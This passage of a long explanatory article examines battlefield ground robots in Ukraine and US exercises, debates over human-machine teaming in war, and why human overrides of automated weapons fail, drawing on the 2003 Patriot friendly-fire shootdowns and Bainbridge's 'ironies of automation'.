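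All this comes from the unit's own commander, who considers the exercise a success. The defences were simulated, and Bell gave no count of missed targets or of the casualties his infantry would have taken. His account is useful evidence of the order in which a brigade would want to do things and how many people it would need, but much weaker evidence that real defenders would be dead before the riflemen arrived.

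Bell also kept control of when his infantry joined the fight. Riflemen in the Fort Moore platoon's exercises had opened fire before the robots could do their work, but Bell held his in reserve until he needed them. He said afterwards that this was the right call.

### From Lyptsi to Operation Vivaldi

Ukraine's attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 was an early version of the same idea. Ryan describes dozens of UGVs and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed. The ground vehicles scouted, cleared mines and fired machine guns. CEPA, a Washington research centre, reports that Ukrainian forces cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk in February 2026 with robots and drones alone. But the new "drone-assault units" that Ukraine's defence ministry announced in April include infantry, and infantry also finished the fight in Operation Vivaldi.

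The Third Army Corps ran Vivaldi around Lyman, in northern Donetsk. Russian forces there were trying to get around the northern end of the "fortress belt", a line of defended cities that includes Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi commands the corps, which Ukraine formed in 2025 around the 3rd Assault Brigade. The best outside account is a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Operation Vivaldi*. The reporters visited the corps' base and interviewed six participants, but could not verify their accounts of the fighting.

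The main obstacle was the "kill zone", a belt stretching more than a dozen miles either side of the front, where drones can make any movement fatal. Before attacking, the corps dealt with small groups of Russians who had slipped through the porous line and settled on the Ukrainian side. According to Eunews, it then suppressed surveillance, disrupted supply and sent machines into the riskiest places before committing infantry.

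Ukrainian air-defence units shot at Russian reconnaissance drones so that Russian commanders could not see the preparations. Ukrainian pilots hunted Russian drone pilots, and jammers disrupted the drones that still flew. Rodion Kudryashov, the corps' deputy commander, said all this had to happen before soldiers could advance even a few hundred metres.

At the same time, longer-range drones struck supply routes and command posts dozens of miles behind the front. Some attacks on fuel, ammunition and repair bases reached as far as 200 km, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Tanky ještě nejsou ze hry*, a Czech report that draws on the Kyiv Independent and other outlets.

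Soldiers then sent in remotely controlled ground vehicles that carried heavy machine guns, grenade launchers or explosives, while other vehicles cleared mines. There was also an air assault without people, in which heavy bomber drones set explosive robots down about 10 km behind Russian lines, according to RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026). Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a robot battalion in the corps, told Blick's *Unterwegs mit den ukrainischen Kampfrobotern* that the Russians took the robots for saboteurs and called off an attack by about 20 armoured vehicles. Nobody outside the corps has confirmed his account, but the flights did happen. Axe (2026) notes in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* that Russian sources published their own footage in July of a drone carrying a ground robot.

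Infantry then crossed the kill zone in small teams, regrouped on the far side and drove the Russians out in October. An earlier attack had lured defenders to one part of the area while other units prepared the main attack elsewhere. Some of the infantry rode in crewed armoured vehicles. In one attack, four of these vehicles carried soldiers up to the positions of Russian drone operators. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said this was probably the first successful tactical breakthrough by mechanised troops on a battlefield dominated by drones. Tanks and armoured carriers therefore contributed to the success that headlines attributed to the robots.

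### How far to trust the figures

Most of the numbers about Vivaldi come from the force that fought it.

| Claim | Who made it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| About 15,700 robot missions and 3,300 tons of cargo | A researcher's article that gives no source | None known |
| 30 km of routes cleared in two nights, with no losses among the engineers who clear mines | Third Army Corps | None known |
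| Robots removed about 60% of anti-personnel mines in the corps' sector | Third Army Corps | None known |
| Robots did 80% of supply and 90% of casualty evacuation during stages of the operation | Zinkevych | None known |
| 277 sq km retaken | Ukrainian military | Independent mapping recorded gains, but totals differ |
| Ukraine lost about seven times fewer troops than Russia | Biletskyi | Reuters could not verify it |

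The mission and cargo totals from RealClearDefense are consistent with each other. They work out at about 200 kg per mission, which would be plausible if most missions were supply runs and only a few were attacks. One Ukrainian supply robot, the Varkhan, can carry up to 300 kg, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. The mission total is also believable next to the national figure for August 2026 in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, though neither comparison proves the numbers.

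The figure for land is less certain. After the operation ended, Axe put the area at about 34 square miles (88 sq km), less than a third of the official total. The difference may come from how contested ground was counted, since both armies had small groups scattered across it.

LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, relayed the corps' estimate that two companies of engineers would have needed a week for the same 30 km. The routes were in the Shandryholove area, where, according to Aktuálně.cz, infantry attacking the village still had to cross a thickly mined field and a river under artillery fire. One team of three got across, and two more turned back after setting off mines. Serhii Halchenko, a battalion commander, said mines caused up to 80% of Ukrainian losses, though he did not give a total.

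Both accounts can be true. The corps said that no engineers died, which doesn't rule out infantry deaths. A cleared route is also only a narrow strip, and if robots removed 60% of the mines, people still had to remove or avoid the other 40% and risked stepping on them.

Even the corps' favourable casualty ratio implies heavy Ukrainian losses. The Ukrainian army put Russian losses at about 8,000. If Biletskyi's ratio is right and covers the same period, Ukraine had more than 1,100 people killed or wounded.

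### Choosing targets and keeping machines running

In the accounts of the exercise and of Vivaldi, a person looked at a screen and decided whether to attack. None of them describes a machine that picked its own target. In Vivaldi, the rank of the person making the decision changed. "There's no major sitting somewhere telling us how many sorties we can fly," a drone-company commander with the call sign Zhora told Reuters.

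Blick's reporter watched this work on another part of the front, with the 159th Mechanised Brigade. A soldier called Sicario sat indoors while his robot carried a machine gun towards the front at 10 km/h. When the robot reached a crossroads, he pressed the trigger and the gun jammed. A rifleman can often clear a jam in seconds, but Sicario had to send the robot several kilometres back to the mechanics. However, the jam did not leave a soldier at the crossroads without a working weapon.

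Repairing and preparing robots takes many people. A robot-platoon commander in the Third Army Corps, call sign Bars, told Army FM, a Ukrainian military radio station, that his soldiers choose wheels for dry summer ground and tracks for mud and winter. The robots' performance depends on quick field repairs and spare parts that fit several models. Ukrainian units also add protection and stronger radio equipment to every new robot before they use it, at a cost of at least 35,000 hryvnias.

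They have to keep doing this because robots do not last long. Lieutenant Viktor Pavlov of the Third Army Corps said that his unit loses about three a day to air attacks, according to 24 Канал. Replacing around 90 a month at the roughly €60,000 Blick reports for a ground robot would cost the unit more than €5 million, though simpler models may cost less. Pavlov considers the losses small compared with the infantry the robots save. The American brigade had a milder version of this problem because its soldiers had to build their drones before they could fly them.

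### Taking ground and holding it

Robots can destroy a position without anyone taking it over. The commander of the robot unit that Blick visited, call sign Demon, described sending robots loaded with anti-tank mines and artillery shells into Russian positions. He played the reporter an intercepted radio call in which a Russian shouted that robots had surrounded them. Ukrainian soldiers then took over the posts, without losses by Demon's account.

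Shandryholove was captured much more slowly, taking more than a month although it covers only 0.17 sq km. The attackers sometimes advanced 2 km in a day and sometimes needed four days for 200 m. After a Russian drone spotted one group, a soldier called Marine and his comrades spent about four hours dodging among the ruins, keeping to concrete paths for fear of mines. A drone then exploded at the door they were hiding behind and concussed the whole group. This happened in a sector where, according to the soldiers' own corps, drones and ground robots always go ahead of the infantry.

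The Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, says Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground, among other tasks. Bars said that in his sector, too, a position cannot be held without an infantryman in it. But robots have begun to do some of this work. Ukrainian troops used a remotely controlled gun robot, the Droid TW 12.7, to hold off attacks at one position for almost six weeks without infantry stationed there. A robot can watch an open approach for a long time, but searching a cellar or detecting that someone has dug in behind the next house is much harder for it.

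The number of machines is another limit. Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics told Kirichenko, a journalist who covers the war, that replacing most front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 UGVs a year. Ukraine planned to field just over 50,000 in 2026. She said combat robots are uncommon because armies are still working out how to use them at scale, not because they have failed. Her company has an interest in that view. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) predicts that robots will have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

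The corps' experience so far fits RAND's expectation. Besides carrying supplies and wounded soldiers, its robots lay and clear mines, string barbed wire and tow away wrecked vehicles. Infantry used to do all these jobs, often under fire. Biletskyi says infantry now does only about 10% of the tasks it did before drones dominated the battlefield.

### Prisoners and civilians

Robots now also lead prisoners towards Ukrainian lines while a small armed robot watches, according to Lisunova in *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive*. Soldiers from the corps used a robot to evacuate civilians from the "grey zone" between the armies.

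In both cases the robot covers the most dangerous stretch of ground. A person still has to notice the surrender, and later search the prisoner, treat his wounds and guard him, because none of the robots in these accounts could do that. This work grows with the number of prisoners, and Ukraine reported 250 in the first three phases of Vivaldi alone.

Soldiers are also likely to misunderstand what is happening when they can see only a machine. Lisunova describes intercepted conversations in which Russian soldiers argued that Ukrainian robots could not have got so far into their rear, and suspected their own side of firing on them. That confusion helps an attacker, but it would be dangerous if the attacker wanted those soldiers to understand an offer to surrender.

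### Changing the plan

Participants told Reuters that a new style of command was central to every step of Vivaldi. The corps had tried to break with a rigid, Soviet-style hierarchy and encourage initiative in the field. Eunews quotes Kudryashov on a cycle of "problem — decision — action". If a junior commander needs several layers of approval to respond to a change, the enemy may act first.

The armoured attacks took even more human planning. The corps trained vehicle crews and infantry separately, modified the vehicles and rehearsed one whole attack in a wargame. Biletskyi admitted he had doubted the attacks would work. He compared any use of armour today to a special operation because it requires so much detail.

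This makes Vivaldi hard to copy. Barros said that few Ukrainian units are as well trained and equipped as the Third Army Corps. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American research centre, said the area had fewer drones than some other parts of the front. The gains also stayed local, and Russian forces had time to form a new line behind the Zherebets River. In November 2026 Russian drones defeated the all-robot attack that Axe reported, so sending robots first does not guarantee success, even for the army with the most practice.

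Biletskyi expects robots to keep replacing infantry. He set his corps the goal of replacing a third of its front-line infantry with robots by the end of 2026. His longer-term estimates have varied. He told the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN that an 80% cut might eventually be possible, but told students at the Kyiv School of Economics that robots could replace up to half. He has ruled out replacing all of the infantry. The remaining soldiers would be a more specialised force for places where robots cannot work, and both he and Zinkevych call this future infantry an elite.

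Biletskyi summed up the corps' approach by saying that infantry wins wars and that "robots go to the enemy first" to protect it. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) is similarly favourable about Vivaldi. Kirichenko wrote it with Xen, an anonymous American special operations veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces. Xen's experience gives him a better view of the fighting than most commentators have, but it doesn't make him neutral.

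### Centaurs and minotaurs

In all of this, people directed machines. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former Army Ranger, argued in 2016 that they should. He called such teams centaurs, after the creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) summarise his argument in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* before rejecting it. In their summary, machines are better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better at handling complicated or unexpected situations and making moral judgements. A team that uses both sets of strengths should therefore beat either alone.

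Scharre's model was an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Radar and a computer control the gun. It could fire without human help, but Army rules keep a person in the loop to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre accepted that people may increasingly be on the loop instead, because fights will speed up.

The military ethicists Sparrow and Henschke think many future teams will be "minotaurs", in which AI chooses the goals and targets and people do the physical work. The name refers to the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body.

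AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can plan routes and rank targets, but robots move poorly over mud, rubble and stairs. It is therefore easier to replace the people who give orders than the people who carry them out. Civilian work already shows this pattern. In Amazon's warehouses, software selects the items to collect and directs workers to them, and logistics systems set truck drivers' destinations and schedules.

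The change in an army could come gradually. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure as a threat, using data from several drones that the soldier cannot see. People tend to trust a system that has usually been right, and if this one has more information than the soldier, ignoring it may put the rest of the squad in danger. After enough such cases, soldiers would treat its advice as an order, even if nobody had given it the authority to command. Armies would also have a strong reason to allow this if, as Sparrow and Henschke expect, minotaurs beat centaurs as fights get faster.

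Their moral argument starts from commanders' duty not to risk their soldiers' lives unnecessarily, which favours AI direction if it saves lives. One objection is that a machine cannot respect a soldier as a person, and it seems wrong to let one send people to their deaths. Sparrow and Henschke take this objection seriously, but reply that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes, that some soldiers die as a result, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They leave the question open, but doubt that anyone can consistently forbid machines to command people while allowing machines to kill them.

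### What the two operations say about the dispute

The Fort Polk breach was a centaur in that people were in charge, although Bell's soldiers flew one machine each and Scharre hoped that one person would direct many. Vivaldi was also closer to a centaur, because people planned the deception and decided when to commit the infantry, and junior commanders were free to make changes.

The physical problems that Sparrow and Henschke describe appeared both at Fort Polk, where UGVs needed to cope better with rough ground, and in Ukraine, where they sank in the mud. Soldiers finished the work on foot. But Sparrow and Henschke also wrote that moving and placing explosives and building defences require people, and robots in Ukraine now carry ammunition, lay mines and string wire. Machines have taken over much of the dangerous physical work while people still do the planning, which is nearly the reverse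 of a minotaur.

Remote operation explains much of this. A UGV can cross a field under fire because a soldier in a shelter watches through its camera and chooses the path. The soldier supplies the perception and judgement that robots lack, so the success of these vehicles doesn't show that robotics has caught up with AI. If better driving software removes the need for that soldier, a commander could direct more machines, or the same software could start directing the infantry's movements.

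Neither operation can really test the prediction about minotaurs, because no AI set the soldiers' goals. A closer case is Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to identify suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. A person approved each target, often after only 20 seconds, according to RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*. People were formally in charge, as in a centaur, but if they approved nearly everything the software proposed, the software was making most of the decisions. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that Scharre's own example, the anti-rocket gun, works the same way.

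Peter Layton, who wrote the RUSI article, thinks who is in charge may matter less than how people and software work together. Designers can give more weight to people or to software, depending on the task. He warns that software favours what can be counted, such as targets destroyed, over what cannot, such as whether an enemy commander will be surprised. Vivaldi supports him on the value of considering what cannot be counted, since the corps depended on secrecy and a feint. Sparrow and Henschke partly agree with Layton, conceding that their contrast is overdrawn and that a team can look like a minotaur at squad level and a centaur higher up. For example, an AI squad leader might answer to a human officer.

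Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US special operations forces, answered a question about using AI to find targets at a conference in Tampa, Florida, in May 2026. "There will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence," he said (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'*). He added that his command tests its AI tools before using them and does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

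Bradley's promise covers the decision to kill, but not other ways AI might direct soldiers. In 2020 an American special operations task force in Afghanistan used a system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks from satellite images, news reports and social media. A future commander could send a patrol to whichever village such a system ranked most likely to be attacked and leave every decision to shoot to the patrol leader. That would keep Bradley's promise, but if the commander always followed the ranking, the software would determine where the soldiers risked their lives.

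## How an override works and where it breaks down

Keeping a human in the loop, as Admiral Bradley has promised, does little good if the human cannot intervene before the machine causes harm. An override takes several steps, and a mistake or delay at any of them can let the machine continue.

Suppose the squad leader in the village has set the vehicle's gun so that it can fire at an armed person unless she stops it. The developers tested the software in clear air, but smoke from a burning car is drifting across the camera, so the vehicle is outside its operating limits. The software gives somebody holding a broom a high score for "person with a rifle". To save that person, someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to intervene and send the command, and the gun then has to respond to it.

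### How each step can fail

The vehicle may give no warning, because image-recognition software can return a high confidence score in conditions its developers never tested, and an alarm that depends on low scores will not sound. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an older form of this problem in factories and aircraft, where an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until nobody can control it. She thought automatic systems "should fail obviously".

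Without an alert, the squad leader has to spot the error herself while she watches her soldiers and listens to the radio. If her army has given her more robots to supervise, she has to watch those too. Telling her to watch the screen more closely won't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

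The camera also limits what an operator can notice. Ukrainian operators see a narrow, delayed picture in which an attacking drone often appears only as a fast-growing dot, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinský robot uhnul ruskému FPV dronu smykem na hlíně* (2026). In October 2026 Ukraine's 25th Brigade published a video of an operator skidding a ground robot out of a drone's path at the last moment. Practised operators can evidently react quickly despite the poor view, but brigades don't usually publish videos of failed attempts, so the video doesn't show how often operators succeed.

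Once she notices a problem, she has to understand it, and a poor display can make this slow. A screen that shows only "rifle, 91%" is less useful than one that shows the score jumping just as the smoke arrived. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing current data beside past and expected values, so that people can see how fast something is changing and in which direction. The advice is based on about 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, which makes it sensible guidance for designers, though nobody has tested it in combat. The USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had a display that left the crew to work out changes in altitude for themselves. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flawed software development contributes to military accidents, identifies this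 as one of the problems aboard the ship.

Operators may not know how to override a function they were never told about. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manuals, so when the sensor failed, pilots had not been taught to override the software's commands. These failures contributed to 346 deaths, and the case appears in the thesis summaries in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*.

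Deciding may take only a second, but the squad leader has to be willing to overrule software that has usually been right. She also needs to know who is in control. In 2017 the commander of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched its steering system to a backup mode that let several stations take control. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. The collision killed ten sailors. A squad leader and a robot operator who both have a stop button could become similarly confused, especially if one can cancel the other's command.

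An override command needs a working link, which an enemy may be jamming. Even if the command arrives, the machine may have no safe way to stop. An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down, as Bainbridge pointed out. A ground robot can, but stopping may be its most dangerous option if it is carrying a wounded soldier across open ground.

### Seven seconds against six

The steps together must take less time than remains before the harm:

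notice + understand + decide + link + stop < time before harm

In an invented example, smoke makes a gun's software unreliable, and the gun fires 6 seconds later. The squad leader needs 2 seconds to notice the error, 3 to understand it and 1 to decide. Her command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the gun takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. The total is 7 seconds, so she is a second too late, although she made no mistake and every part of the override worked.

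Buying a faster radio would not save her, because the link takes only half a second. Three other changes would:

| Design | Time the override takes | Time before the gun fires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 7 s | 6 s | 1 s too late |
| Software warns of poor visibility 3 s before its results become unreliable | 7 s | 9 s | 2 s to spare |
| Gun pauses for 5 s before firing | 7 s | 11 s | 4 s to spare |
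| Gun needs her authorisation | No deadline | Never fires without approval | No shot |

Early warnings and pauses both have drawbacks. An early warning is useful only if it is usually right, since soldiers will learn to ignore one that goes off at every puff of dust. A 5-second pause gives more time to a person whose broom was mistaken for a rifle, but also to a real rifleman.

Requiring authorisation adds little delay as long as she is paying attention. If the person in the window has a rifle, her approval reaches the gun after 6.5 seconds, only half a second later than the gun would have fired by itself. But if she is busy dragging a wounded soldier behind a wall, the gun does not fire, no matter how long the rifleman keeps shooting. Military Times reports that the US Army chose authorisation for a counter-drone turret in a recent trial at Fort Bragg, North Carolina.

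Designers also need to allow for slow reactions. If the squad leader is tired and takes 5 seconds to notice the error instead of 2, the override takes 10 seconds. The pause still leaves enough time, with a second to spare, but the early warning no longer does.

Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. For slightly slower failures, people can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. By her standard, a gun that fires within 6 seconds should not depend on someone noticing a silent error.

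### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of this kind happened during the invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computers classify them, and the crew see the results as icons on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems.

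Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that had just begun its descent while returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. They were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them.

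The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They could check it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power. The cockpit may not have displayed the fault. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment.

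Other units might have recognised the Tornado, but the battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. This left them without a full picture of the airspace. They were also newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported.

Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The RAF inquiry says about a minute, and FlightGlobal says less than a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. Some of the gap may arise because The Cove's figure includes the missile's flight time. The inquiry's figure is probably the best estimate of the decision time, because the investigators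 had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

Even a minute was little use to a crew that had no way to check the icon. The inquiry found that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, because waiting might have killed them if the icon had been right.

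Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

### A pause that did not hold

After the Tornado's loss, commanders introduced something like the default pause in the table. They kept Patriot's launchers on standby to give people a second look. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

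On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their signals could create false missile tracks, which *Machine Failing* calls "ghost tracks". Crews had seen false tracks before. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, describing how operators saw spurious missiles that sometimes "didn't exist at all".

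Hawley writes that the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near where the ballistic missile should have been, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and Hawley's own earlier report instead say that the aircraft itself was misclassified. In both versions, the crew saw an icon for a missile that did not exist.

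The pause had worked until then. It failed because one action both readied the launchers and let them fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate command to fire would have given him the second look that commanders wanted.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for him because he did not abort the missile after launch, although Patriot lets operators do so. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. The official inquiry was harsher on the soldiers than Hawley was, finding that they had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the public summary did not explain how.

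The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. This was the strictest form of authorisation, and Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at places Patriot was defending.

### What the investigators concluded

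The Defense Science Board (2005) credited Patriot with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board found that the system's "largely automatic" operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks and not the war they were in. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which those nine missiles arrived, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

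With a ratio like that, even an excellent classifier produces dangerous mistakes. At a hypothetical error rate of one friendly flight in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, the software would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been false. A crew told to trust the system without question would have had no good way to tell the false alarms from the real ones.

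The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises, and improve information sharing between air-defence units.

Hawley investigated the shootdowns for the Army in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, commander of its air-defence centre, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that nobody can sustain that kind of vigilance, so an army should not design a system that depends on it.

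Hawley was just as critical of the crews' training. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the training did not cover this. It consisted largely of what an Army inquiry called "rote drills". The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions and moved operators on before they became proficient. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

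Years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had made matters worse. In a briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft "have atrophied".

*Machine Failing* puts more weight on design. It argues that even experienced operators would have struggled because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. The contractor developed the software in a fixed sequence and left most testing with users until the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley largely agrees that the problems began years earlier, with designers who left operators to handle whatever the software could not.

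The Tornado case supports the argument about design, since vigilance could not have supplied the missing codes or radio equipment. The F/A-18 case is more mixed, because better training might have taught the officer what his order would do, but a better design would also have made the order harder to misunderstand.

Hawley has a personal stake in this account, since he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and *Patriot Wars* is partly about how it ignored him. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about control and training. After the war, when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added more checks before firing, but in 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short.

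He does not want people to approve every shot, because he thinks operators who insisted on controlling each engagement would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

### The hardest tasks and the least practice

Bainbridge had explained much of this 20 years before the war. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to include the hardest parts. The operator then mostly watches and takes over only when something has gone wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than before the job was automated.

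Without practice, operators lose both the physical skill of controlling a machine smoothly and their knowledge of how it behaves, which they learn by controlling it and seeing what happens. They also need a sense of the current situation. A soldier who has to take over a robot under fire may have three seconds to get one, whereas Bainbridge noted that workers who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

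She also saw a contradiction in the monitor's job. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to check those decisions as they happen. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The same could happen with ground robots. Most Ukrainian operators steer them by hand, so they get constant practice. The operator on the Lava regiment's supply run steered for only a small part of the route. If that becomes normal, operators will get much less practice, and they will probably be left with the difficult stretches. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators whose successors would not have the same skills. An army with a generation of drone pilots who learned to steer by hand may not notice the loss of skill until those pilots leave.

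She suggested that operators control the machine by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Michael Brode's thesis, one of those that Air University summarises, similarly recommends training with the automation on and off, so that operators learn when to override it.

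Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, and her paper argues from other people's studies rather than reporting an experiment on soldiers. It does not show that manual control is safer. Its lasting point is that an advanced system makes the human contribution more important, so the person watching it must be skilled. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up this point. The point is a caution for armies that hope robots will let them train operators for less time.

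### What a machine does when the link is lost

If the link goes down, nobody can override the machine until the link is restored. During that time, the machine's behaviour depends on what designers and commanders chose beforehand. It can stop, return, continue its task or finish an attack that someone has already approved.

Stopping is the simplest choice and usually the safest for bystanders. Centrum.cz reports that a robot that depends entirely on remote operation no longer responds to its operator when it loses the signal, which has roughly the same effect. But a robot sitting still near the front is an easy target, and someone may have to risk their life, or another robot, to recover it.

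Returning makes sense for a scout that can retrace its route until the signal comes back. But the robot has to navigate by itself, and it could lead an enemy drone to its operators. Clear public examples of Ukrainian ground robots returning automatically are hard to find.

Continuing after a lost link suits robots used for supply and evacuation. According to UA.News, soldiers of the Lava regiment said their robot's software would help them keep working when communications or Starlink, the satellite internet service, failed. They expected the greatest benefit in evacuating the wounded, where a stop could kill the passenger. The run did little to test this, because an operator was able to take over and no report mentions a lost link.

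Aerial drones already commonly finish attacks that a human has approved. Once a pilot has picked a target, terminal guidance can take over for the last part of the flight, when the radio signal often fails. This raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS research summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One company sells the guidance module for $50 to $100. The figures come largely from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to overstate them, but the gain is large enough that some exaggeration would not change the conclusion that terminal guidance improves hit rates.

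A person chooses the target, but if the link fails and a civilian car then pulls up beside the target, the pilot cannot call the drone back. The software usually controls the drone for only a short time, which limits the danger. But the longer a drone can fly after losing contact, the more can change before it arrives.

Jammers cannot block a control signal sent through a fibre-optic cable, and the operator does not need a clear line of sight to the robot. In spring 2025 the Ukrainian defence-technology agency Brave1 tested seven models of ground robot controlled this way, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). But the cables can catch on rocks and plants, and they can tangle when several robots use the same route. Brave1 therefore thought the robots suited one-way attacks better than supply runs. None of them had reached the front at the time.

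Ordinary ground robots are also harder to jam than aerial drones, according to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). This may be one reason remote operation has lasted so long on the ground. Hills and buildings can still cut the signal, even without jamming.

### Jamming and the case for autonomy

Jamming is one of the best reasons to give a machine more autonomy, because a robot that can work without its operator is still useful when the operator cannot reach it. But jamming also blocks the command to stop. At the same time, it can make an override more likely to be needed if it pushes the machine outside its operating limits, for example by corrupting its satellite position.

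None of the changes in the table fully solves this. With the link down, an early warning cannot reach the squad leader, and a 5-second pause doesn't help because she cannot send an override. Requiring authorisation still protects the person with the broom, but it also lets an enemy stop the gun from firing by jamming the link. An army that loses soldiers this way will be tempted to let its guns keep firing without a link.

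A sensible compromise is to treat functions differently when contact is lost. The vehicle could keep driving to a sheltered spot with its gun locked. If a commander wants the gun to keep working, someone has to set limits before the link fails on where, for how long and at what it may fire. People then have to make these decisions earlier, when they know less about what the vehicle will encounter. If the squad leader hears from the neighbour about the family in the house only after the jamming starts, she will know that the gun should not fire but be unable to stop it.

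## When a human override improves the result

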